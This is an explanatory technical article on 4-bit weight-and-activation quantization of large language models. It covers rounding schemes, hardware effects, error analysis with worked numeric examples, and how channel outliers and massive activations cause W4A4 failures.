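# Outlier-suppressing pretraining and 4-bit weight-and-activation (W4A4) quantization

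## What is the difference between weight-only and weight-and-activation quantization?

Quantization represents the numbers in a neural network with fewer bits than the network used in training. A large language model's weights are the parameters it learned in training, normally stored in 16 bits each. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and the user's text as it runs. Weight-only quantization reduces the weights, commonly to 4 bits, and leaves the activations at 16. Weight-and-activation quantization reduces both, so the processor can multiply 4-bit numbers by 4-bit numbers.

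Most language models lose little quality when engineers round their weights to 4 bits. Many break down when the activations are rounded to 4 bits as well, in large part because of outliers, a small number of activations far larger than the rest. Engineers can work around outliers in a finished model, or they can prevent them from forming by changing pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (word fragment) of a text.

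### Linear layers and the transformer block

Nearly all the weights in a language model's blocks belong to linear layers. A linear layer computes

Y = XWᵀ

where X holds the layer's input, with one row per token and one column per channel, and W holds the weights, with one row per output channel. Each number in Y is a sum of products: take a token's row of X, multiply it entry by entry with a row of W, and add everything up. In a layer with 4,096 input channels, that sum has 4,096 terms. The activations that matter for quantization are the entries of X.

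A transformer stacks dozens of similar blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) lists seven weight matrices in a standard block: four in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the feed-forward part (gate, up and down). The feed-forward matrices are larger. In Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, they hold 80.8% of the weights in these seven matrices.

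What connects the blocks is the residual stream, a vector for each token to which every part of every block adds its output. Liu (2026), in *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU*, writes a block in two lines:

y = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))

z = y + FeedForward(RMSNorm(y))

RMSNorm (root-mean-square normalization) keeps the size of the stream under control before a linear layer uses it. It divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square value, then multiplies each channel by a gain that the model learned in training:

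RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε)

Here γᵢ is the gain of channel i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A γᵢ of 10 makes channel i's input to the next layer ten times larger for every token. After training, an engineer can multiply the gains into the following weight matrix and set them all to 1 without changing the model's output. This moves the uneven sizes from the activations to the weights.

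In attention, the query, key and value projections all take the normalized residual stream as input. The model compares each token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. The output projection maps that average back to the residual stream. The key-value cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

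The feed-forward part of most current models has the SwiGLU form:

FeedForward(x) = down( silu(gate(x)) ⊙ up(x) )

The gate and up projections each widen the vector, from 4,096 to 14,336 channels in Llama-3-8B. The function silu pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the down-projection then narrows the product to the vector's original width. So five of the seven matrices take the normalized stream as input, while the output projection and the down-projection take intermediate results computed within the block. The input to the down-projection is a product of two activations, so it can be very large even when both are only moderately large.

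Attention also multiplies activations by each other when it compares queries with keys and when it averages the values. Experiments on 4-bit activations often leave those steps unquantized. For example, *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) rounds the weights and inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits and keeps the rest of the model at its original precision.

### Rounding to 4 bits

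The plainest scheme is symmetric absolute-maximum rounding. For a set of numbers xᵢ and a width of b bits,

s = max|xᵢ| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

qᵢ = round(xᵢ / s)

x̂ᵢ = s · qᵢ

The computer stores the integers qᵢ and the scale s, the distance between neighbouring levels of the rounding grid. Each reconstructed value x̂ᵢ is within s/2 of the original. At 4 bits the denominator is 7, so the integers run from −7 to 7. For example, the largest of the numbers 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and 2.1 is 2.1, so the scale is 2.1/7 = 0.3. The numbers are stored as the integers 1, −4, 3 and 7 and reconstructed as 0.3, −1.2, 0.9 and 2.1, so only the third changes.

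One variant, used in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026), multiplies the scale by a clipping ratio of at most 1. A ratio below 1 makes the steps finer but cuts the largest values down to the top level. Asymmetric rounding adds an offset so that the grid runs from the smallest value to the largest instead of being centred on zero. Some newer hardware formats use an unevenly spaced grid of 4-bit floating-point numbers.

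A scale group is a set of numbers that share a scale. It can be a whole tensor, one row of W, one row of X (one token), or a short block of neighbouring values, such as 32 or 128. Smaller groups reduce rounding error because a large value coarsens the grid for fewer neighbours, but each extra scale takes up memory. For example, a 16-bit scale for each block of 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

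Not every grouping suits the hardware, either. With one scale βₘ for token m and one scale αₙ for weight row n, the layer's output is approximately

Yₘₙ ≈ βₘ · αₙ · (sum over k of the integer products)

and the processor can do the whole sum in integers and apply the two scales once at the end. A separate scale for each input channel of X would deal neatly with a channel that is always large. But it would change from one term of the sum to the next, so it could not come out in front. Blocks along the channels are a compromise, in which the processor sums each block separately and rescales the partial sums before adding them together.

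Round-to-nearest (RTN) applies such a formula directly, with no further correction. It is the simplest form of post-training quantization (PTQ), which quantizes a finished model without training it further. Better PTQ methods choose the rounded weights more carefully. According to *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025), early methods tried to keep the rounded weights Ŵ close to W, whereas recent ones try to keep the layer's output XŴᵀ close to XWᵀ. Matching the output requires a sample of typical inputs, called calibration data. GPTQ, a widely used method of this kind, rounds the weight matrix one column at a time and after each column adjusts the remaining ones to cancel part of the error.

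In quantization-aware training (QAT), the model computes its predictions with rounded numbers during training, so it learns weights that tolerate rounding. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients. Vlassis and colleagues describe the standard practice as using rounded numbers in the forward pass and high precision in the backward pass.

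### What W4A16, W4A8 and W4A4 do on the hardware

The usual shorthand gives the bits per weight after a W and the bits per activation after an A. W4A16 is weight-only quantization, with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. W4A8 and W4A4 also quantize the activations, to 8 and 4 bits respectively. An optional third part gives the precision of the key-value cache, as in W4A4KV4.

Which scheme is more useful depends on whether the model is reading the prompt or generating its answer. It first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. In both phases, the processor has to fetch each linear layer's weights from memory and then do the multiplications. According to *Disaggregated Quantization* (Panferov, Kleinegger and colleagues, 2026), for a layer with H input and H output channels and T tokens, the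 processor moves on the order of H² + TH numbers and does on the order of TH² arithmetic operations. In decoding for a single user, T is 1, so each weight is fetched for only one multiplication and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. On a long prompt, each weight is used for thousands of tokens, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

*BitPrefill* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of operations per byte moved. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer in 16 bits, the result is about 1 operation per byte for a single token and 1,024 for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Somewhere between those lengths, the limit on speed shifts from memory to arithmetic. *QUIK* (Ashkboos, Markov and colleagues, 2023) profiled a layer from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA GPU and found that memory was the limit at 1 and 16 tokens, and arithmetic above about 128.

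W4A16 quantization cuts the weight traffic from memory to roughly a quarter. The GPU loads the packed 4-bit weights, rebuilds 16-bit values from them on the fly, and multiplies those by the 16-bit activations. According to *A Shape-Adaptive Architecture with Disaggregated Quantization for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), the minimum time to decode a token falls in proportion to the weights' bit-width. But the multiplications take as much compute as before, and Ashkboos and colleagues note that unpacking the weights adds a little more, so weight-only quantization does not speed up the processing of a long prompt.

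W4A4 speeds up the multiplication itself. The GPU quantizes each token's activations as they arrive, multiplies 4-bit integers by 4-bit integers on its tensor cores (circuits built for matrix multiplication), adds up the products in 32-bit integers, and applies the scales at the end. The sums won't overflow, because the largest possible product is 7 × 7 = 49, and 4,096 of those add up to about 200,000, well below the 32-bit limit of about two billion. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical peak for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 of about 1,321 trillion 4-bit integer operations per second, eight times the 165 trillion it can reach in 16-bit floating point. Real gains are smaller. In tests by Panferov and colleagues on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 4-bit weight-only quantization and W4A4 both sped up decoding almost threefold, but only W4A4 sped up prefill, by a factor of 1.49.

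W4A8 is a compromise between the two. The serving system in *QServe* (2024) unpacks 4-bit weights to 8 bits and multiplies them by 8-bit activations on the 8-bit tensor cores. This rounds the activations much less coarsely than W4A4 does, but the weights must be unpacked, as in weight-only quantization, and that step runs on the GPU's slower general-purpose cores. *LiquidGEMM* (2025), a paper on speeding up W4A8, traced 21% of the processor stalls in one QServe layer to a single subtraction step in the unpacking.

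Serving many users at once has much the same effect as a long prompt. The processor fetches each weight once and uses it for every user in the batch, so arithmetic speed matters again and W4A4 becomes attractive for decoding too. But each request has its own key-value cache, as *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) explains, so cache traffic grows with both the number of users and the length of their texts. Some schemes therefore give the cache its own bit-width.

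The same model can use both schemes. Panferov and colleagues store one set of 4-bit weights and round the activations during prefill to save time. They leave the activations unrounded during decoding because rounding them there would save nothing.

### Fixed weights, changing activations

Weights are the same for every user and prompt, so an engineer can round them once, before anyone uses the model. That leaves time to search for the best clipping threshold, run GPTQ over calibration data, check the result and start again. Ashkboos and colleagues quantized a 70-billion-parameter model this way in less than two hours on one GPU.

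Activations don't exist until the model runs on a prompt, so the GPU has to quantize them while the user waits. At every linear layer, it finds the largest value in each token's row, computes a scale, rounds the row and packs it. Even this simple absolute-maximum rule adds noticeable time. In Chen and colleagues' implementation, quantizing and packing 2,048 tokens took 15.6 of the 60.1 microseconds that a whole layer needed. An elaborate error-correcting method like GPTQ would be too slow to use on activations during inference.

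Calibration can still help a little with activations. In many models the same few channels have large values whatever the text, so Ashkboos and colleagues use sample sentences to find those channels in advance, then keep them in higher precision. The actual values, and therefore the scales, still depend on the prompt and can't be known in advance.

### Measuring outliers and damage

An outlier is an activation far larger than the others that share its scale. Replace the 2.1 in the earlier example with 21, and the scale grows to 3 while the other three numbers all round to zero. Researchers use several measures of how bad the outliers in a model are:

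- The crest factor is the largest magnitude in a scale group divided by the group's root-mean-square value. It is 1 when all magnitudes are equal and can reach √G in a group of G values.
- The max-to-median ratio (MMR) is the largest magnitude divided by the median one. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compute it for each token and usually average over tokens. Its minimum is 1 and it has no upper limit.
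- Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. The subtraction makes it zero for a Gaussian (bell curve).

Kurtosis can differ enormously between models. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, report an excess kurtosis of 0.04 for a model they trained to avoid outliers and 1,818.56 for standard models. Comparing such figures across papers is risky because they measure kurtosis differently, so the figures are most meaningful when they come from the same paper and the same place in the model. He and colleagues compute each channel's root-mean-square value over all tokens, then take the kurtosis across channels without subtracting 3, so their lowest possible value is 1. Liu takes the worst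 channel in each layer and averages over layers. Vlassis and colleagues measure at the output of the last block.

The standard measure of the damage from rounding is perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss on a sample of text. Lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were picking evenly among 20 candidates. In a 300-million-parameter model that Liu trained, RTN quantization to W4A4 raised perplexity from 23.6 to 1,727, leaving the model unusable.

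Smaller rises in perplexity are harder to interpret. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared ways of rounding activations to 4 or 6 bits on four models and found that, in 33 of 34 pairs, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on factual questions. But with the best-tuned 4-bit settings, perplexity rose by only 6–16% while accuracy on those questions fell by 10–23%, mostly on rare facts. Ordinary text seldom depends on rare facts, so a modest gap in perplexity between two W4A4 models may hide a larger gap in factual accuracy.

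## Why can a model survive 4-bit weights and fail with 4-bit activations?

An outlier harms a model mostly by making the other activations less accurate. If a token's activations share one 4-bit scale, a single very large value can make all the others round to zero. If only the weights are in 4 bits, every activation keeps its exact value, and the outlier only magnifies the rounding errors of the weights it multiplies.

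### The terms of the output error

Call the rounding errors ΔW and ΔX, so that the quantized layer multiplies X + ΔX by W + ΔW. Expanding the product and subtracting the exact output XWᵀ leaves an error of

XΔWᵀ + ΔXWᵀ + ΔXΔWᵀ

The weight error, XΔWᵀ, is the output error from quantizing only the weights, and the activation error, ΔXWᵀ, is the output error from quantizing only the activations. The joint error, ΔXΔWᵀ, is the product of the quantization errors in the activations, ΔX, and in the weights, ΔW.

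| Scheme | Weight error XΔWᵀ | Activation error ΔXWᵀ | Joint error ΔXΔWᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W4A16 | from 4-bit rounding | none | none |
| W4A8 | from 4-bit rounding | from 8-bit rounding | yes |
| W4A4 | from 4-bit rounding | from 4-bit rounding | yes |

The joint error is usually small. If the weight and activation rounding errors are each about a tenth of the values being rounded, their product is about a hundredth of the output. Jokar therefore leaves the joint error out of the analysis, but notes that this is only an approximation at W4A4.

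The joint error Δx·Δw is no longer small when an activation x rounds to zero. Then Δx = −x, so the joint error is −x·Δw, which exactly cancels the weight error x·Δw. Only the activation error, −x·w, remains. The output loses that activation's whole contribution, and rounding the weight more accurately would not restore it.

Jokar also shows that if the weight and activation rounding errors are independent and average out to zero, they neither reinforce nor cancel each other on average, so their expected squares add up. Going from W4A16 to W4A4 therefore keeps all of the weight error and adds an activation error, whose size depends on how well the activations fit a 4-bit grid.

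### One outlier among eight activations

Suppose eight activations share a scale: 0.5, −0.8, 1.1, −0.3, 0.9, −1.2, 0.6 and 60. The 4-bit integer grid (INT4) has levels from −7 to 7, so its step is 60/7 = 8.57. The 8-bit grid (INT8) has levels from −127 to 127, so its step is 60/127 = 0.47. Without the outlier of 60, the largest magnitude would be 1.2 and the INT4 step would be 1.2/7 = 0.17.

| Original value | INT4, step 8.57 | INT8, step 0.47 | INT4 without the outlier, step 0.17 |
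|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.94 | −0.86 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| −1.2 | 0 | −1.42 | −1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | – |

The outlier is preserved exactly because the largest value always falls on the top quantization level. The other seven values round to zero in INT4. A value rounds to zero when it is smaller than half a step, which is 1/14 of the largest value at 4 bits and 1/254 at 8 bits. Here those thresholds are 4.3 and 0.24, so INT8 keeps even the smallest value, 0.3, but rounds it to 0.47.

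One way to measure the loss is to divide the total squared error of the seven small values by the sum of the squared values. The result is 100% in INT4, 2.9% in INT8, and 0.4% in INT4 without the outlier. For these seven values, removing the outlier reduces the error more than adding four bits does.

When the INT4 row is multiplied by a weight matrix, each output is 60 times the outlier's weight, with no contribution from the other channels. Another token with the same outlier but different small values would produce the same output, so the difference between the two tokens in this row is lost. A real row has thousands of channels instead of eight, but using one scale for the whole row has the same effect.

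### Estimating the noise from the crest factor

The crest factor c gives a quick estimate of the damage. If the steps are fine compared with the values, a rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the step. The mean square of such an error is s²/12. Write M for the group's largest magnitude and σ for its root-mean-square value, so that c = M/σ. At 4 bits s = M/7, so the ratio of noise to signal is

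(s²/12) / σ² = (M/σ)² / (12·7²) = c² / 588

At 8 bits, 127 replaces 7:

c² / (12·127²) = c² / 193,548

At the same crest factor, 4-bit rounding produces about 329 times as much noise as 8-bit rounding. A group with a crest factor of 8 has noise equal to 11% of its signal at 4 bits and 0.03% at 8 bits. Doubling the crest factor quadruples the noise at either width. Jokar estimates that a doubling loses about 0.8 of a bit when only four bits are available.

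Group size also matters because it limits the crest factor. The maximum for a group of G values is √G, which is 5.7 for a group of 32, 11.3 for a group of 128 and 64 for a whole row of 4,096 channels. Jokar gives the example of a group with fifteen ordinary values and one outlier, which has a crest factor of 3.7. A group of 128 with the same outlier would have a crest factor of about 6.6, because the additional ordinary values lower the average.

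The estimate can be quite accurate. For Jokar's group of sixteen the formula gives noise of 2.3% at 4 bits, and the measured figure is 1.9%. In the eight-value example it works well in two cases and badly in the other:

| Case | Crest factor | Estimated noise | Actual noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | 2.83 | 1.4% | 0.13% |
| INT8 | 2.83 | 0.0041% | 0.0039% |
| INT4 without the outlier | 1.45 | 0.36% | 0.41% |

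The s²/12 formula fails for INT4 because the steps are far too coarse for its underlying assumption. When a value rounds to zero, its error is the value itself, which may be much smaller than the typical error the formula assumes. At 4 bits, the formula gives more noise than signal once the crest factor exceeds about 24, which is impossible because rounding to the nearest level can never lose more than the whole signal. A row of 4,096 channels can have a crest factor as high as 64. At 8 bits, even that maximum gives an estimated noise of only 2.1%.

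The actual figure of 0.13% is misleading because seven of the eight values are lost. The outlier supplies almost all of the group's signal and has no error, so the ratio for the whole group is a poor measure of the error in the other values. A low noise ratio is reassuring only if the large values are also the ones that matter to the next layer.

The formula assumes that the scale covers the largest value, so it doesn't include clipping error. It also assumes evenly spaced levels, which 4-bit floating-point formats don't have.

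### Outliers in weight-only quantization

Outliers still matter when the activations stay in 16 bits. The weight error XΔWᵀ multiplies the rounding error in each weight column by the corresponding activation, so a large activation amplifies it. If every weight in the eight-value example is off by 0.01, the outlier alone changes the output by 0.6, while the seven small activations together change it by at most 0.054. If the weight errors are independent and equally large on average, 99.9% of the expected squared error comes from the outlier's column.

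This is why the better methods for rounding weights look at activations. For weight-only quantization, the squared output error over a set of sample tokens is exactly

‖XΔWᵀ‖² = trace(ΔW · XᵀX · ΔWᵀ)

The matrix XᵀX has one row and one column per input channel. Each diagonal entry is the sum of a channel's squared activations over the sample, so it determines how much an error in that channel's weights adds to the output error. The off-diagonal entries measure how much two channels rise and fall together. As Jokar explains, GPTQ minimizes the output error calculated from this matrix. It uses the off-diagonal entries to find where one weight error can offset another. For example, if two channels always have equal activations, an error of +0.01 in one weight and −0.01 in the other cancel completely.

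AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization), another widely used method for 4-bit weights, uses the same information more simply. Before rounding, it multiplies the weight columns that act on large activations by a factor and divides those activations by the same factor, which leaves the output unchanged apart from rounding error. With a factor of 4, the outlier of 60 becomes 15. If the larger column doesn't raise the scale of its group, the weight's rounding error is still about 0.01, so the output error falls from 0.6 to 0.15. Too large a factor would raise the scale and make rounding coarser for the other weights in the group, so AWQ searches for a good compromise.

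Even without such methods, the outlier does less damage when only the weights are quantized than when the activations are too. It multiplies its weight's error and the weight's correct value by the same factor, so a weight that is 5% off gives a product that is 5% off. The other seven activations keep their exact values and still contribute to the output through their own weights.

Weights also fit the 4-bit grid better than activations do. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, measured the rounding error of weights in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format with a separate scale for each block of 16 values. Across six models, plain rounding changed the weight matrices by about 9.5% of their magnitude. The error was practically the same for freshly initialized matrices, so training had not produced enough extreme weights to make the matrices harder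 to round.

### How an ordinary model degrades

Park and colleagues trained several versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens. Their baseline used Adam, a standard optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights during training), and had severe outliers. They quantized it with plain round-to-nearest and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2 and its average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

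| Weights | Activations | Key-value cache | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits | 11.4 | 41.5% |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits | 21.6 | 39.7% |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits | about 100,000 | 26.5% |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | about 80,000 | 26.8% |

With a 16-bit cache, going from W4A8 to W4A4 changes only the width of the activations, yet it raises perplexity from 21.6 to about 100,000. The model's average accuracy is then about what guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions with four options. Quantizing the cache as well makes hardly any difference because the model already performs so poorly.

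Park and colleagues also found this failure in twelve other open models of similar size (1.1 to 1.8 billion parameters). The models' average scores ranged from 35.8 to 50.2 before quantization and from 26.2 to 29.3 with weights and activations rounded to 4 bits.

The W4A8 row doesn't isolate the effect of 4-bit weights, because activations are also rounded to 8 bits. That rounds to zero any value smaller than 1/254 of the largest in its group, and this model had very large outliers. The table has no setting with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, so it can't show how much of the rise from 11.4 to 21.6 comes from the weights. In the same experiments, the rise at W4A8 was only from 11.2 to 12.2 for a model trained to avoid outliers, but this comparison doesn't separate the two effects either, because outliers enlarge both the weight error and the activation error.

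*ReQuant*, a paper on improving already quantized weights, does compare W4A16 with W4A4 on the same models. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the quantized model's next-token probabilities are from the original's:

KL = sum over tokens of p · ln(p / p̂)

Here p is the probability that the original model gives a token, and p̂ is the probability after quantization. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. On Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-14B, *ReQuant* (2026) reports much larger divergence and perplexity at W4A4 than at W4A16, even though the W4A4 models used a rotation, a change of coordinates that spreads outliers over many channels.

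### Why weight errors do so little harm

A model can tolerate a weight error of 9.5% per matrix with little loss of accuracy, even though each of its dozens of blocks adds its own error to the residual stream and passes on the errors of earlier blocks. When Chen and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4 without any calibration, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. Most of that drop came from WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, where accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The quantized model scored slightly higher than the original on two of the other benchmarks.

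Something that a model acquires in training must hold down the errors from 4-bit weights. The usual explanation, that the rounded weights are close to the original ones, can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues quantized a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-32B. Its rounded weights were just as accurate as the trained model's, but the error in its final residual stream was 5.5 times larger, or 6.7 times larger relative to the size of the stream. They found the same pattern in OLMo3-7B, another open model.

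Part of the answer is that new errors tend to point in the opposite direction to inherited ones. Let e be the error in the residual stream before a block, and d the error in what the block adds to the stream. After the block, the squared size of the error is

‖e + d‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖d‖² + 2 e·d

If the two errors, e and d, are unrelated, their dot product e·d is close to zero and their squares add up from block to block. The dot product is negative when the errors point in partly opposite directions, and this cancels some of the squared error. In the trained Qwen3-32B, this cancellation removed 50.2% of the squared error added by the first 48 of its 64 blocks. In the randomly initialized copy, the dot-product term was at most 0.16% of the newly added squared error at any block.

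Chen and colleagues then looked for the source of the cancellation. They split each block's error into the part its rounded weights would cause with a clean input and the part caused by an input that is already wrong. The two parts were similar in size, but the second produced 99.9% of the cancellation. This means the errors cancel because trained blocks partly correct disturbances in their input, not because the rounding errors of different blocks happen to offset each other.

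An intervention by Chen and colleagues supports this account. In blocks 17 to 48, they kept each new error the same size but turned it at right angles to the inherited error, so that it could no longer cancel anything. The final relative error rose 2.9 times. When they reversed the cancelling errors instead, it rose 8.4 times. In checkpoints of OLMo3 and of Pythia, an older family of open models, this cancellation was nearly absent at the start of training and clear by the end.

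The last step, from the residual stream to the next-token probabilities, further reduces the effect of the error. In Qwen3-32B, quantization rotated the final vector by about 12.5 degrees on average. The model scores each candidate token by comparing this vector with a stored vector for that token, and the angles between them changed by only about 0.16 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, rotating a vector in a random direction barely changes its angle to any one fixed vector. The scores of the most likely tokens changed least in relative terms.

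These averages have exceptions. At about 0.28% of positions, the size of the residual stream in the quantized model differed sharply from the original, and Chen and colleagues excluded those positions from their main analysis of how errors accumulate. Averaged over several models and datasets, cancellation offset 50% of the added relative error without these positions and 30% with them. Although benchmark losses were small, quantization changed the most likely next token at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text.

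Activations may be harder to quantize than weights because rounding them adds more error. Blocks can offset part of a 10% disturbance, but they have no obvious way to restore a row in which nearly every value has become zero. This explanation is more plausible than a difference in cancellation, because Chen and colleagues observed cancellation with 4-bit activations too.

Quantizing only the weights can also ruin a model if the precision is low enough. The NVFP4 result comes from a large model and small blocks, both of which help. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025) tested AWQ with one scale for each output channel, a much coarser grouping. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights raised the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity by 8%, from 9.73 to 10.5. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose by 23%, from 20.9 to 25.8. With 2-bit weights, the 0.6-, 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter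 models all had perplexities above six million, even though their activations were still in 16 bits.

### Is quantizing more tensors always worse?

Quantizing only the weights to 4 bits can change a model's output more than quantizing both weights and activations to 8 bits. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that W8A8 quantization of Qwen3-32B had a KL divergence of 0.0055 from the original model. AWQ with 4-bit weights and unquantized activations had a divergence of 6.86, about 1,250 times as much.

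Verma wanted a faster way to generate sample answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. A quantized copy can generate these answers only if its probabilities stay close to those of the model in training. The test runs both models on the same text, and a copy passes if the average divergence over the generated tokens is below 0.05. The W8A8 model computed a new activation scale for every token, while the AWQ model had a fixed scale for each group of weights. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely token, the AWQ model picked a different token from the original for 137 of 320 tokens.

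The AWQ figure is far outside the normal range for 4-bit weights:

| Test | Model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Verma, AWQ | Qwen3-32B | 6.86 |
| Verma, AWQ through other software | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.387 |
| Chen and colleagues, NVFP4 weights | Qwen3-32B | 0.045–0.090 |
| *Integer-Exact Microscaling*, MXFP4 weights | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.199 |
| *Integer-Exact Microscaling*, MXFP4 weights | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.046 |

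Chen and colleagues used the same 32-billion-parameter model with the simplest rounding, and their divergence was 76 to 152 times smaller. The figures from *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) are for MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format with blocks of 32 values. The tests differ in format and text, but hardly enough to explain the gap. A divergence of 6.86 means the quantized model typically gives the original's choices about 950 times less probability than the original does. At that divergence, perplexity should rise several hundredfold, but AWQ raised it by only 8% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

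The share of changed tokens doesn't fit Verma's divergence well, either. In *Integer-Exact Microscaling*, the smaller model's top prediction changed at 28% of positions, with a divergence of just 0.199. Verma's AWQ model disagreed on 43% of tokens, which seems too few for a divergence of 6.86.

Verma names two possible confounds. The published AWQ model uses a different 16-bit number format from the original, and its makers did not disclose their calibration data. In another software library, the same AWQ model produced invalid numbers from the second layer on, which Verma blames on a bug in that library. Verma describes the W8A8 figure as a last-token divergence, but the stated test averages over all generated tokens, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Verma also calls W8A8 about 50 times cleaner. That ratio doesn't match the two figures for the 32B model, but it does match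 a separate AWQ result of 0.2864 on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The ratio of 1,250 is therefore not a reliable measure of W8A8's advantage over 4-bit weights, but it is still believable that W8A8 has an advantage. If the W8A8 figure is right, it is 8 to 16 times lower than the divergence Chen and colleagues measured on the same model with ordinary 4-bit weights.

Verma attributes the result to the scales, since each token gets a new scale that adapts to its outliers, while one outlying weight coarsens the grid for its whole group. That may contribute, but the comparison can't isolate this effect because W8A8 also gives the weights twice as many bits. The extra bits alone could account for the difference. The estimate gives 1.5% noise for 4-bit weights with a crest factor of 3. Quantizing both these weights and the activations to 8 bits would produce as much noise only if the activations had a crest factor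 of about 54, close to the maximum of 64 for a row of 4,096 channels.

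## Which activations inside a transformer do the damage?

In an ordinary model, most of the damage comes from the activations that linear layers read from the residual stream, where a few channels are large for nearly every token. The input to the feed-forward down-projection causes the second most damage. Its extreme values move from channel to channel and arise inside the block, so reducing outliers in the residual stream doesn't remove them. The best evidence for this ranking comes from a single small model, though work on larger models supports parts of it.

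### Channel outliers and massive activations

A channel outlier is a channel whose values are large for many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single enormous value at a particular token and channel.

In *LLM.int8()* (August 2022), Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues described channel outliers, which they defined as channels that reach a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens, they found about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in six channels. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. The growth looked gradual when they plotted it against perplexity instead of size, so size alone may not be the cause.

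These channels hurt quantization. With one scale per token, 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 16.48. When Dettmers and colleagues kept only the outlier channels in 16 bits, perplexity returned to 12.45. But the channels can't be deleted, because setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by 0.1%.

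*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, February 2024) describes much rarer single values. It defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, a layer's output contained at most four among about 40,000 activations. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2. They were always in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B they appeared only on the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appeared on words such as "and" and "of".

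By the 2022 definition, Llama-2-7B had 10 outlier channels and Llama-2-13B had 25, and none of them contained a massive activation. Massive activations hardly vary with the text. Zeroing them destroyed Llama-2-7B's performance, but replacing them with their average values left its perplexity unchanged at 5.47. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses them as constants, and link them to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention whatever their content.

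When 4-bit rounding uses one scale per token, a massive activation damages only its own token's row, while a channel outlier damages nearly every row. Normalization doesn't help much. Suppose a token has one activation of 2,622 and 4,095 activations of 0.2. RMSNorm divides them all by about 41, which leaves one value of 64 and the rest at 0.005. Unless the learned gains shrink the large channel, the rest still round to zero. This may do little harm if the token's activations are mostly constants anyway. If all tokens shared one scale, the same large value would make nearly every activation in the text round to zero.

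The two kinds also start in different places. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found that channel outliers start at the first normalization layer, where the learned gains enlarge particular channels. Massive activations come from an early feed-forward block, and the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network. The last layers then largely cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

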